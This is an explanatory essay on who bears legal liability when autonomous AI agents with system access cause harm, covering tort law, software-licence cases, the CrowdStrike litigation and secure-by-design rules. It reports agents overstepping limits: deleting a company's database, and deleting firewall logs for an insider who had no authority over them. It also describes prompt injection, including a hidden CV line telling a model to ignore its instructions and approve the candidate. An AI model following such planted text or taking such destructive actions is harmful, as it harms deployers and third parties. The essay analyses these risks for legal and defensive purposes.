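# Who should bear liability when an autonomous AI agent with system access causes harm

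## What is an agent with system access, and whom could a victim sue?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can edit a file, run a command or make a payment itself. It has system access when someone has given it the credentials and permissions to read, change or delete things on a computer system. Businesses now use agents to write software, handle support tickets and update records, so an error can destroy data, as happened at the software company PocketOS, or reach into somebody else's network, as happened at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

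Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and nobody can yet say with confidence who bears it when an agent is involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, no court had ruled on an agent's act as such and no legal regime divided responsibility among the firms in the chain behind an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the fitness of existing law as an open question, partly because outsiders may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks such doubts are exaggerated, since courts have long dealt with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases. Herbosch argues that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) needs targeted changes for AI, not a new regime. For now, a victim has to sue under the ordinary legal categories, which depend heavily on who controlled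 what.

### How an agent acts on a computer system

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, describes a loop. A person states a goal. The model picks a tool, and the program around the model carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The model then picks again, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or someone interrupts it. An agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, without anyone having written out those steps beforehand.

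The tools work because the agent holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of authority. Claude Code, running in its user's terminal (the window for typed commands), can run any command the user could. If the user's key opens the customer database, the agent can open it too. When the agent sends a well-formed delete command with a valid key, the database deletes the data.

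Permissions determine which actions an agent may take and which of those it may take without asking. Anthropic offers a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in automatic mode. The product also copies each file before editing it so the user can undo the change. These copies do not protect databases and other remote systems, where mistakes do the most damage.

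Security specialists recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over the logs, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow the deletion. The agencies advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that advice rules out giving a coding agent any access to a live customer database.

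### Extensions and prompt injection

An extension is third-party code or instructions that give an agent a new tool or skill, such as a connector to a calendar or a payment service. Many extensions use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of the 30 prominent agents it examined support the protocol.

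An agent's model reads an extension's description when choosing a tool and reads the extension's output afterwards, so the extension's developer can influence what the agent does next as well as what the extension itself does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all that access and can approve payments, while the audit logs appear to show a trusted agent operating normally.

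An attacker may be able to misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which requires no compromised code. The attacker places text in material the agent reads, and the agent wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C explains that database engineers largely solved SQL injection, an older and similar-looking attack, by making the software keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's and the candidate's. Developers can train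 models to resist and can mark outside text as untrusted, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem, and so recommends limiting what an agent can do while it reads outside text.

In court, a developer would struggle to call prompt injection a surprise, because a government agency has published warnings about it. A claimant would also find it hard to argue that a careful developer would have removed the weakness, because nobody knows how. The parties are therefore likely to argue about how much damage an injected instruction could do and who should have limited it.

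### The parties and what they control

One company may train the model and another build the agent. Apart from the leading AI companies and Chinese developers, who run their own models, most of the firms in the study by Staufer and colleagues relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The software kit in Anthropic's *Agent loop* lets other firms put the loop behind Claude Code into their own products. A full cast looks like this:

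| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, including its resistance to injected instructions |
| Agent developer | The loop, the built-in tools, the default permissions, confirmation steps and logs |
| Extension author | The extension's code, description and updates |
| Marketplace | Which extensions it lists, how it checks them and when it removes them |
| Deployer | Whether to use an agent, for what task and with which credentials; backups and monitoring |
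| User | The instruction, and the approval of single actions where the agent asks |
| Outside attacker | The planted text or malicious code |
| Victim | Often nothing, unless the victim is also the deployer |

Companies combine these roles in different ways. OpenAI develops both the model and the agent in ChatGPT Agent, and hosts the computers it runs on. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves customers to fill in templates, set triggers and decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call this a "joint product" of platform and customer, in which neither side can see everything the other contributed. Developers also partly choose how control is divided, since companies that sell tools for building agents often make safeguards optional and leave customers to switch them on. Someone who installs a free agent on a home computer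 may be deployer, user and victim at once.

Victims also differ in whether they chose to use the AI system. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in the treatment. A firm whose agent deletes the firm's own database is like the driver, because it chose the agent and set its permissions. If the agent damages the server of a third party, someone with no contract with the developer or deployer, that victim is like the patient, because they had no say in either decision.

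A victim cannot sue the agent because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, started from that premise in a legal statement of July 2026, and the law firm Freshfields reports that courts must therefore divide responsibility among people and companies. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Any attacker is liable in principle, but victims often cannot identify attackers or make them pay.

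### The grounds for a claim

A deployer will usually look first at its contract with the developer. It can claim for a broken promise without proving carelessness, but the contract may also cap or exclude the developer's liability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the taskforce's statement, describes contract as the probable main route under English law, with negligence applying where no contract settles the matter.

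Third parties have no contract to sue on. In the nineteenth century, this usually defeated a claim against the maker of a faulty product. According to Lawfare, an American court broke with that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick*, and people who were not party to the sale have since been able to sue makers in tort.

The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a claimant in the United States must ordinarily prove: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose an agent wrecks a stranger's server and the stranger sues the developer. The stranger must show that the developer owed care to people who were never its customers (duty), and that a careful developer would have made the agent ask before acting (breach). The stranger must also show that the harm would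 not have happened without the breach and was a reasonably foreseeable result of it (causation). As for damage, courts readily compensate injury and damage to property but are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, and much of what agents destroy may count as purely financial loss.

Foreseeability is the element that worries Yao, because neither the developer nor a user who gave a loose instruction can predict the chain of steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that a court need only ask whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable, which they plainly are. Yao accepts that this helps to show somebody owed a duty, but argues that it does not settle how to divide the blame between developer and user.

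Under strict liability, a victim can recover even if the defendant took care. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents, gives the example of a chemical plant that follows every safety standard and still pays when a leak injures people in nearby villages. Product liability is a narrower form. The claimant need not show that the seller was careless, but must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that the claimant can sue anyone in the supply chain. They also point out that this liability may not be fully strict. When a claimant alleges a design defect, meaning a danger built into every copy that a better design would have avoided or reduced, courts often compare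 alternative designs, which comes close to asking whether the maker took care. Whether software counts as a product is also disputed because it resembles a service too, and someone harmed by a service normally has to prove negligence.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong. An employer is liable when an employee drives carelessly on company business, but ordinarily not when the employee acts outside the job. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the taskforce's statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, because the system is not a legal person. Gabison and Xian, writing about American law, are more open to treating an agent like an employee. They also describe claims that do not need this analogy, because a deployer may itself be at fault for choosing an agent without proper checks or for failing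 to supervise it. And if a human employee carelessly gave the agent the wrong key, the employer is vicariously liable for that employee in the usual way.

### An invented example

A firm lets a coding agent with one extension work on its live systems. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent deletes the firm's customer database, at a loss of $1,000,000. The agent's developer could add a confirmation step, which makes the agent ask a person before it deletes anything. This would cost $4,000 a year per customer and cut the chance of deletion to 0.5%. The firm, as deployer, could keep a separate backup out of the agent's reach for $3,000 a year. The chance of deletion would stay at 2%, but the loss would fall to $100,000.

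In a variant of this example, the agent damages a stranger's system instead. The probability of harm and the size of the loss are the same, and the confirmation step works equally well, but the deployer's backup doesn't help the stranger.

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives the expected loss per year. Adding the price of precautions gives the total yearly cost, whoever pays it.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss, firm's own database | Total, firm's own database | Total, stranger's system |
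|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Confirmation step | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Backup | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $23,000 |
| Both | $7,000 | $500 | $7,500 | $12,000 |

For the firm's own database, the backup alone is cheapest, because adding the confirmation step would cost another $4,000 to save $1,500. For the stranger's system, the confirmation step alone is cheapest, and money spent on the backup would be wasted. The best precaution is therefore the deployer's backup in the first case and the developer's confirmation step in the second, even though the agent and the million dollars at stake are the same. Real parties would not know these figures so exactly, and people who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them.

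### When several parties are at fault

A victim can sue more than one defendant, and Yao observes that tort law has long had ways to divide liability among them. Suppose the stranger in the example sues both companies, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the deployer. Under joint and several liability, the stranger may collect the whole $1,000,000 from either company. A developer that paid it all could then seek $400,000 from the deployer, which is called contribution. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer bears that loss. If the law instead makes each defendant liable only for its own share, the stranger collects $600,000 from the developer and bears the remaining loss. American states differ on which rule applies.

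Comparative fault also reduces a careless claimant's recovery by its share of the blame. If the firm sues over its own database and the court finds it 40% to blame for keeping no backup, the firm recovers at most $600,000, and less if its contract sets a lower cap.

All of this assumes that a court can work out the percentages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents handle one task, scattered logs and opaque reasoning can hide which component or design choice caused the error. Interface's brief would hold the firms that built the model, the agent and its supporting software jointly responsible, so the victim would not have to identify the cause. It would still leave the deployer partly liable, even for a highly autonomous agent, because a business that expected to escape all blame would have little reason to be careful about what it deployed.

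## Why have software makers seldom paid for the harm their products cause?

Businesses that lose money because of faulty commercial software have rarely recovered more than the price of the program. American courts reached that position without a statute exempting the industry. They enforce licence terms that limit liability, bar tort claims for purely financial loss, hesitate to call software a product, and sometimes treat a criminal's act as the real cause of the harm. Each of these rules blocks only some claims.

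### Licence terms

A software licence usually disclaims warranties, which are promises about quality, and limits damages to the fee paid. The buyer often sees these terms only after paying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that such terms can still bind the buyer. ProCD had copied thousands of telephone directories onto discs and sold them to consumers under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The court enforced the licence because he had a chance to read the terms and return the discs for a refund.

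ProCD's licence restricted what the buyer could do. Four years later, in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (Johnson, 2000), the Washington Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a clause that limited the maker's liability to the licence fee. Mortenson, a nationwide building contractor, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for a Seattle hospital. The program stopped with the same error message 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then found that the bid was $1.95 million too low. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* (2001) puts the total at $70 million. An internal memo showed that Timberline had known of a bug about two months before Mortenson ordered its copies.

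The majority held that Mortenson had accepted the licence by using the software, even if nobody there had read it. Mortenson argued that Timberline's silence about the bug made the clause unconscionable (too unfair to enforce). The court disagreed, reasoning that such clauses exist to allocate unknown risks between businesses. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the licence was only a proposal to change an existing contract, because Timberline's dealer had signed Mortenson's purchase order before delivering any licence.

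The majority also relied on evidence that the whole industry used such licences. That reasoning is a little circular, because each vendor that disclaims liability makes disclaimers more ordinary. The trial judge had said the case might have gone differently in 1985. But the court stressed that Mortenson was an experienced commercial buyer. It contrasted the clause with one a New York court had refused to enforce, which made computer buyers pay a $4,000 advance fee to arbitrate a complaint.

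### The economic loss rule

A customer whose licence blocks a contract claim may try to sue in tort instead. The economic loss rule usually prevents this when the loss is purely financial, meaning that it does not stem from "something broken or someone bleeding", as the law firm Miller Nash puts it in *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts*.

In the leading American case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had malfunctioned because of defective parts. They sought more than $8 million for repairs and for income lost while the ships were out of service. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that tort law protects people and their other property from danger, whereas a commercial buyer disappointed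 by a product's performance can bargain for a warranty or buy insurance. The decision governed maritime law, but most states apply some version of the rule in their own tort law.

Mortenson's underpriced bid was a purely financial loss. Destroyed data is harder to classify, because courts disagree about whether data is property that can suffer damage. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming and computer function after a power cut as physical damage. In a 2003 case about AOL's software, a federal appeals court held that data and programs were not tangible property. Both rulings interpreted insurance policies, so they do not bind a court in a tort case, but a firm whose agent had deleted its database would face the same argument over whether data is tangible property.

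The rule has an exception for duties that exist independently of the contract. In the case that alarmed Miller Nash, a property developer claimed more than $1.5 million from an engineer, and the Washington Supreme Court let the negligence claim proceed because an engineer may owe such duties as a professional. Software companies have mostly escaped this argument, since courts have generally declined to recognise "computer malpractice". One reason is that programmers, unlike engineers or doctors, have no licensing body whose standards a court can apply.

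### Products and bodily injury

Product liability applies only to products, which American courts have traditionally taken to mean tangible things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the information in the book as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might, like the charts, count as a product. That remark did not settle the question, which stayed open for decades. Courts have applied sales law to software more readily, and in Mortenson's case both sides accepted that the rules for the sale of goods covered the program.

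The doubt matters much less when the software is built into a machine that hurts someone. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped out of control as she left an Oklahoma highway. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. An expert who had examined Toyota's source code testified that a software failure could open the throttle and disable the safeguards meant to catch it. Nobody could show that this had happened in Bookout's car, and an earlier NASA study had found no electronic cause for such accidents. The jury still awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

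None of the usual barriers applied. A car is plainly a product, the economic loss rule does not cover death and injury, and a licence could hardly have bound a passenger. The case also weakens the claim that code is too obscure for a jury to judge, although the plaintiffs needed costly access to the source code and a lot of expert time.

### The attacker's crime

When a hacker exploits a flaw, the software's maker can argue that the hacker caused the harm. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause, and it relieves the original wrongdoer of liability if a court considers it sufficiently independent. A Kentucky case, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), shows that liability can depend on the second person's state of mind. A railway spilled petrol in a street, and it exploded when a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had acted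 carelessly, but not if he had acted maliciously, because nobody had to anticipate such a crime.

Modern courts more often ask whether the crime was the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal data of some 62,000 employees from a hospital group's computers and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data and that the thieves' crime did not remove that duty, because the precautions were meant to prevent theft. The court also declined to apply the economic loss rule, because the duty did not come from a contract. UPMC stored the data but did not write the vulnerable software, so the decision does not establish that a software maker owes the same duty. It still weakens a maker's argument that hacking is unforeseeable, especially when the maker sells protection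 against it.

### The case for making vendors pay

These doctrines would do little harm if buyers could recognise secure software and pay more for it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain why a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. The same can happen with software. Suppose half the programs on sale are secure and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are insecure and worth $60. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $80. If a secure program costs $90 to make, its maker loses money and leaves the market, so only insecure programs remain.

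Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied this reasoning to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He added that software markets often reward the company that gains the most users first, because people want the program that others already use. A company that delays release to fix security flaws may lose the market to one that ships early and repairs its program later.

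Anderson also compared how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund a customer unless they could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof in practice fell on customers. American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud, which Anderson attributed to more careful spending. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the example shows why he cared more about who bears the loss when security fails than about how much is spent on security.

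The security writer Bruce Schneier argued for much of the 2000s that vendors underinvest in security because their customers and others bear the losses. In 2002 the US National Research Council report *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* suggested that lawmakers consider exposing software vendors and system operators to more liability for breaches. Congress did not act on the suggestion, but the idea reappeared in the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy.

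Dan Geer, then head of information security at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, made the most concrete proposal in a 2014 speech at the Black Hat security conference. He borrowed a rule from the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp. A vendor that delivered its complete source code in a form the customer could build, and let the customer disable any part of it, would owe no more than a refund. Any other vendor would be liable for whatever damage its software caused in normal use. The rule links liability to control, since customers who can inspect and remove a dangerous function can partly protect themselves. But few customers could audit a large program, so the rule depends on outside experts doing it for them.

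### How well do the replies hold up?

Software companies answer that no program is free of bugs. That is true, and it is a reasonable objection to the second half of Geer's rule, which would make a vendor pay for an error that no reasonable amount of testing would have found. But negligence law requires only reasonable care, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Timberline had found its bug, but because of the licence, no court had to decide whether a careful company would have warned every customer.

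Customers also misconfigure systems, ignore warnings and neglect backups. Comparative fault already accounts for these mistakes, and a jury might have blamed Mortenson heavily for sending out a bid after 19 error messages. They are a poor reason to protect the vendor completely, particularly when the vendor chose the default settings that the customer left unchanged.

The argument that attackers are to blame is stronger morally than practically, because attackers seldom pay for the harm they cause. Others can also share the blame. A lock maker does not owe compensation for every burglary, but it may reasonably have to pay if any key opens its lock. The dispute should be about how much resistance to attack a buyer was entitled to expect.

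The worry about small firms and open-source authors is stronger. Someone who gives code away earns nothing from it to pay for damages or insurance, and may simply stop publishing. Geer's rule would protect most of these authors because they already supply the source code and the right to change it, so they would owe only a refund, which is nothing for free software. Companies that build the code into products they sell could carry the liability instead. Small commercial vendors would not be exempt in this way, and some would probably leave the market.

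Prices would also rise, because they had been too low while other people bore part of the software's cost. In the invented example from the previous section, a developer liable for damage to strangers would add the confirmation step for $4,000 a year and expect to pay $5,000 in damages, so each customer's price might rise by $9,000. Strangers would no longer bear an expected loss of $20,000, so society would gain $11,000, minus the cost of litigation.

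When a program fails, a corner shop may lose a day's takings and an airline hundreds of millions, even if both paid about the same for it. If the vendor must cover both losses, the shop helps to pay for the airline's insurance. The airline knows its own exposure better than the vendor does, and it can negotiate terms, buy insurance or keep spare systems. This more careful version of the price argument is a good reason to enforce liability caps between large businesses, but not to deny compensation to injured people or to strangers, who had no opportunity to negotiate.

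### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' recent lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike tests the vendors' case at its strongest, because both parties are large companies. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, and crashed more than eight million Windows computers. CrowdStrike could not blame an attacker, because none was involved. Delta put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

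Delta sued in Georgia that October, using nearly every legal theory that might get around the contract. Its complaint (Delta Air Lines, 2024) alleged breach of contract, fraud, gross negligence, a product defect, unfair business practices and two kinds of trespass, one of them under Georgia's computer crime statute. Delta later withdrew the product liability and unfair practices claims. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that she dismissed the fraud claims outright, but Stempel reports that a narrower one survived, concerning a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". The passage of the order that Transportation Today quotes fits Stempel's account better, because it rejects only the claim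 about statements made before the parties signed their contract in June 2022.

For the gross negligence claim, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have caught the error by testing the update on a single computer. For the trespass claim, it alleges that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike says the contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems. Ellerbe did not decide who was right. Georgia judges may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain that it cannot succeed.

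The contract caps CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, but many courts will not let a contract excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Delta has to win on one of these grounds to recover a large sum. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's broader attack on the economic loss rule, noting that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to stay in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss. Delta's own conduct could also reduce the damages. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's ageing systems and its refusal of help for the delay.

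The case has not reached trial. CrowdStrike (2026) said in its June quarterly report that the parties were still exchanging evidence, nearly two years after the outage.

Stranded passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse when they sued it for negligence and public nuisance, seeking the cost of hotels, new flights and missed work. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit in June 2025 because a federal law deregulating airlines overrides state claims that would significantly affect airlines' services. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that Pitman reasoned that liability would give security vendors an incentive to change their services for airlines, which is what supporters of vendor liability want. The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. Because the dismissal rested on a law about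 airlines, it does not settle what people without a contract could claim after an outage at a bank or a hospital.

Customers and their insurers seem to have absorbed most of the other losses. United Airlines' cyber insurance left the airline to bear the first $50 million itself, according to a court filing described in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026). The insurer that made the filing alleges that United has already recovered some of its loss from unnamed third parties. CrowdStrike called its settlement offers to customers "immaterial" and expected its own insurers to cover them in full. The market penalty was modest for such a large failure. CrowdStrike gave customers discounts and extra services and reported slower sales, but its annual recurring revenue still grew by 24% in the year to April 2026, to $5.5 billion. Customers may have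 judged Falcon worth the risk, or may have found it too troublesome to replace.

### Which barriers protect the makers of agents?

Liability caps in software licences apply to AI agents almost unchanged when the claimant is the deployer. A firm whose coding agent deletes its database is in much the same position as Mortenson. It will have clicked to accept the terms, which makes its agreement easier to prove than if they had come on a leaflet in a box. A cap does not bind a stranger whose server the agent damages, because the stranger never agreed to it.

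The economic loss rule will also defeat many deployers' claims, especially those for lost sales. The rule is usually justified on the ground that the buyer could have bargained for protection. That reasoning doesn't apply to strangers to the contract, but many courts still refuse their purely financial claims because they fear that one accident could produce an unlimited number of them. A stranger whose data was corrupted therefore has a better chance than one who only lost business during an outage, if the court treats data as property.

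Doubt about whether software is a product is already weakening, as judges let some product claims over chatbots proceed. Agents ought to weaken it further, because the court in the mushroom case was protecting the expression of ideas, and an agent that deletes a database is taking an action. An attacker's crime gives agent makers even less protection, since an agent can destroy data with no attacker involved and prompt injection is a well-known risk.

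Delta's trespass claim against CrowdStrike suggests a new legal risk for developers of AI agents. Because the deployer gives the agent its credentials, the developer can usually argue, as CrowdStrike does, that the customer authorised the access. That defence is weaker if the agent ignored an explicit restriction, or if the developer's update loosened the agent's permissions without the deployer's consent.

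The argument that customers misconfigure their systems is stronger for agents, because deployers decide what an agent can access. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since businesses could otherwise replace employees with software and deny responsibility for its mistakes. The deployer would then compensate the third party who was harmed, but might be unable to recover any of that money from the developer. Timberline's licence excluded liability to the customer even for claims brought by other people. An agent developer with a similar clause could omit a $4,000 confirmation step and bear none of the resulting loss unless the third party sued it directly.

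## What have secure-by-design policies changed, and should following them protect a company from lawsuits?

Governments can push developers to add a confirmation step without waiting for a lawsuit. They can refuse to buy agents that lack one, ask developers to promise one, or ban the sale of agents without one. Supporters call this approach secure by design, meaning that makers build security into products and their default settings so that customers don't have to add it. The United States tried purchasing rules and voluntary promises, and has since dropped its government-wide purchasing rule. The European Union passed a binding law, whose main duties begin in December 2027. None of these measures compensates victims, but they do produce written standards, and several American proposals would protect companies from liability if they follow such standards.

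### American policy since 2021

The federal government buys enough software to influence how vendors write it. President Biden used that influence in an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), which required agencies to buy only securely developed software, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Statement on Enhancing the Security of Federally Procured Software* (2022). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then published a list of secure development practices. The budget office told agencies to collect an attestation, a signed statement that the vendor followed NIST's guidance. It issued these instructions in two memoranda, in 2022 and 2023, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

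The standard attestation form covered how a vendor protected its development systems, tracked third-party code and checked for vulnerabilities, so a vendor could sign it truthfully and still sell an agent that deleted databases without asking.

The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy went further and called for a law to make software companies liable. In the central passage, reproduced in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, the law would stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk settings. It would also create a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it has followed a stated standard. Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* quotes the aim of placing responsibility on "the stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes". Such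 a law would have weakened licences like Timberline's, although a start-up without market power could have kept its disclaimer. The White House planned a legal symposium to explore the options, but Congress never passed the law.

Meanwhile the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried persuasion. Its 2023 guidance, written with foreign partners, asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving it to them. In May 2024 it launched a pledge with seven goals for companies to work towards within a year. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists them:

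- expand multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
- eliminate default passwords
- eliminate whole categories of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy for people who report vulnerabilities
- put more data in vulnerability reports
- give customers more information about intrusions

The number of companies that had signed the pledge rose from 68 at the launch to more than 250, by CISA's count. After six months, Jack Cable, who helped to lead the effort, told The Record that it had "exceeded expectations". There is little evidence that security improved. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to accounts that the companies wrote themselves, and the pledge let each company choose how to demonstrate progress. These accounts don't show whether signatories suffered fewer breaches than similar companies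 that didn't sign.

Some of the changes were real. Microsoft, for example, told business customers to turn on multi-factor authentication by 15 October 2024. But Microsoft was already under pressure after Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts it hosted, so the pledge may have been only part of the reason.

In January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed a second order. In a passage quoted by the security company Anchore, he complained that some federal suppliers promised to follow secure practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. To address this, the order set requirements for vendors' attestations and for validating them, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. President Trump removed these requirements in June 2025 but kept NIST's work on updating its practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that his administration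 also withdrew the plan to write attestation into federal procurement rules.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ended the original mandate on 23 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), it complained that the rules had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Each agency can now write its own requirements, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. The Biden administration had also noticed that a signed form is weak evidence of security, but it wanted to check the forms, whereas the Trump administration stopped requiring them.

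Steven Lipner, who runs the software industry group SAFECode, disputes that the forms were a heavy burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he says that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. His group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), Lipner had opposed tort liability and instead recommended the 2021 order and openness about development processes. With the mandate gone, that alternative to liability depends on individual agencies and on customers who know what to ask for.

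### The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes secure design a condition of selling software in the EU. It defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The definition includes commercial products that the manufacturer gives away. A company that puts its own brand on another firm's agent would therefore have the manufacturer's duties.

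The Act leaves a large gap for agents. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that the Act applies only to software that the manufacturer supplies for users to operate on their side, so software that runs remotely usually falls outside it. A coding agent that a customer installs, such as Claude Code, is probably covered. An agent that runs on its developer's computers, such as ChatGPT Agent, probably isn't, although it could delete the same database with the same key. Separate EU cybersecurity rules apply to many cloud providers.

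Remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design, so Anthropic's model would presumably count as part of Claude Code. A small firm whose agent calls another company's model is in a less certain position. If that model counts as a third-party component, the firm must take care that using it doesn't compromise the agent's security.

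Manufacturers must assess their product's security risks and then meet the requirements that the assessment shows to be relevant. Several of these suit agents well:

- Products must have secure default settings, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.
- Manufacturers must protect data and commands from changes that the user hasn't authorised.
- Products must record relevant activity, including access to data and changes to it, although users may turn the records off.
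- Security updates must install automatically by default where that is appropriate, with an easy way to opt out.

Manufacturers must also test their products regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about the ones they fix. This support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

Prompt injection makes it hard to apply the Act's requirement that manufacturers, where relevant, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that reads outside text has such a weakness, and nobody knows how to remove it. Read literally, the requirement could keep most useful agents off the European market.

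Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because the Commission accepts that manufacturers cannot eliminate all risk. But Orrick reports that a manufacturer may not use cost or its own tolerance for risk to decide how much risk is acceptable. If no available measure deals with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. For agents, that probably means restricting what they can do after they read untrusted text.

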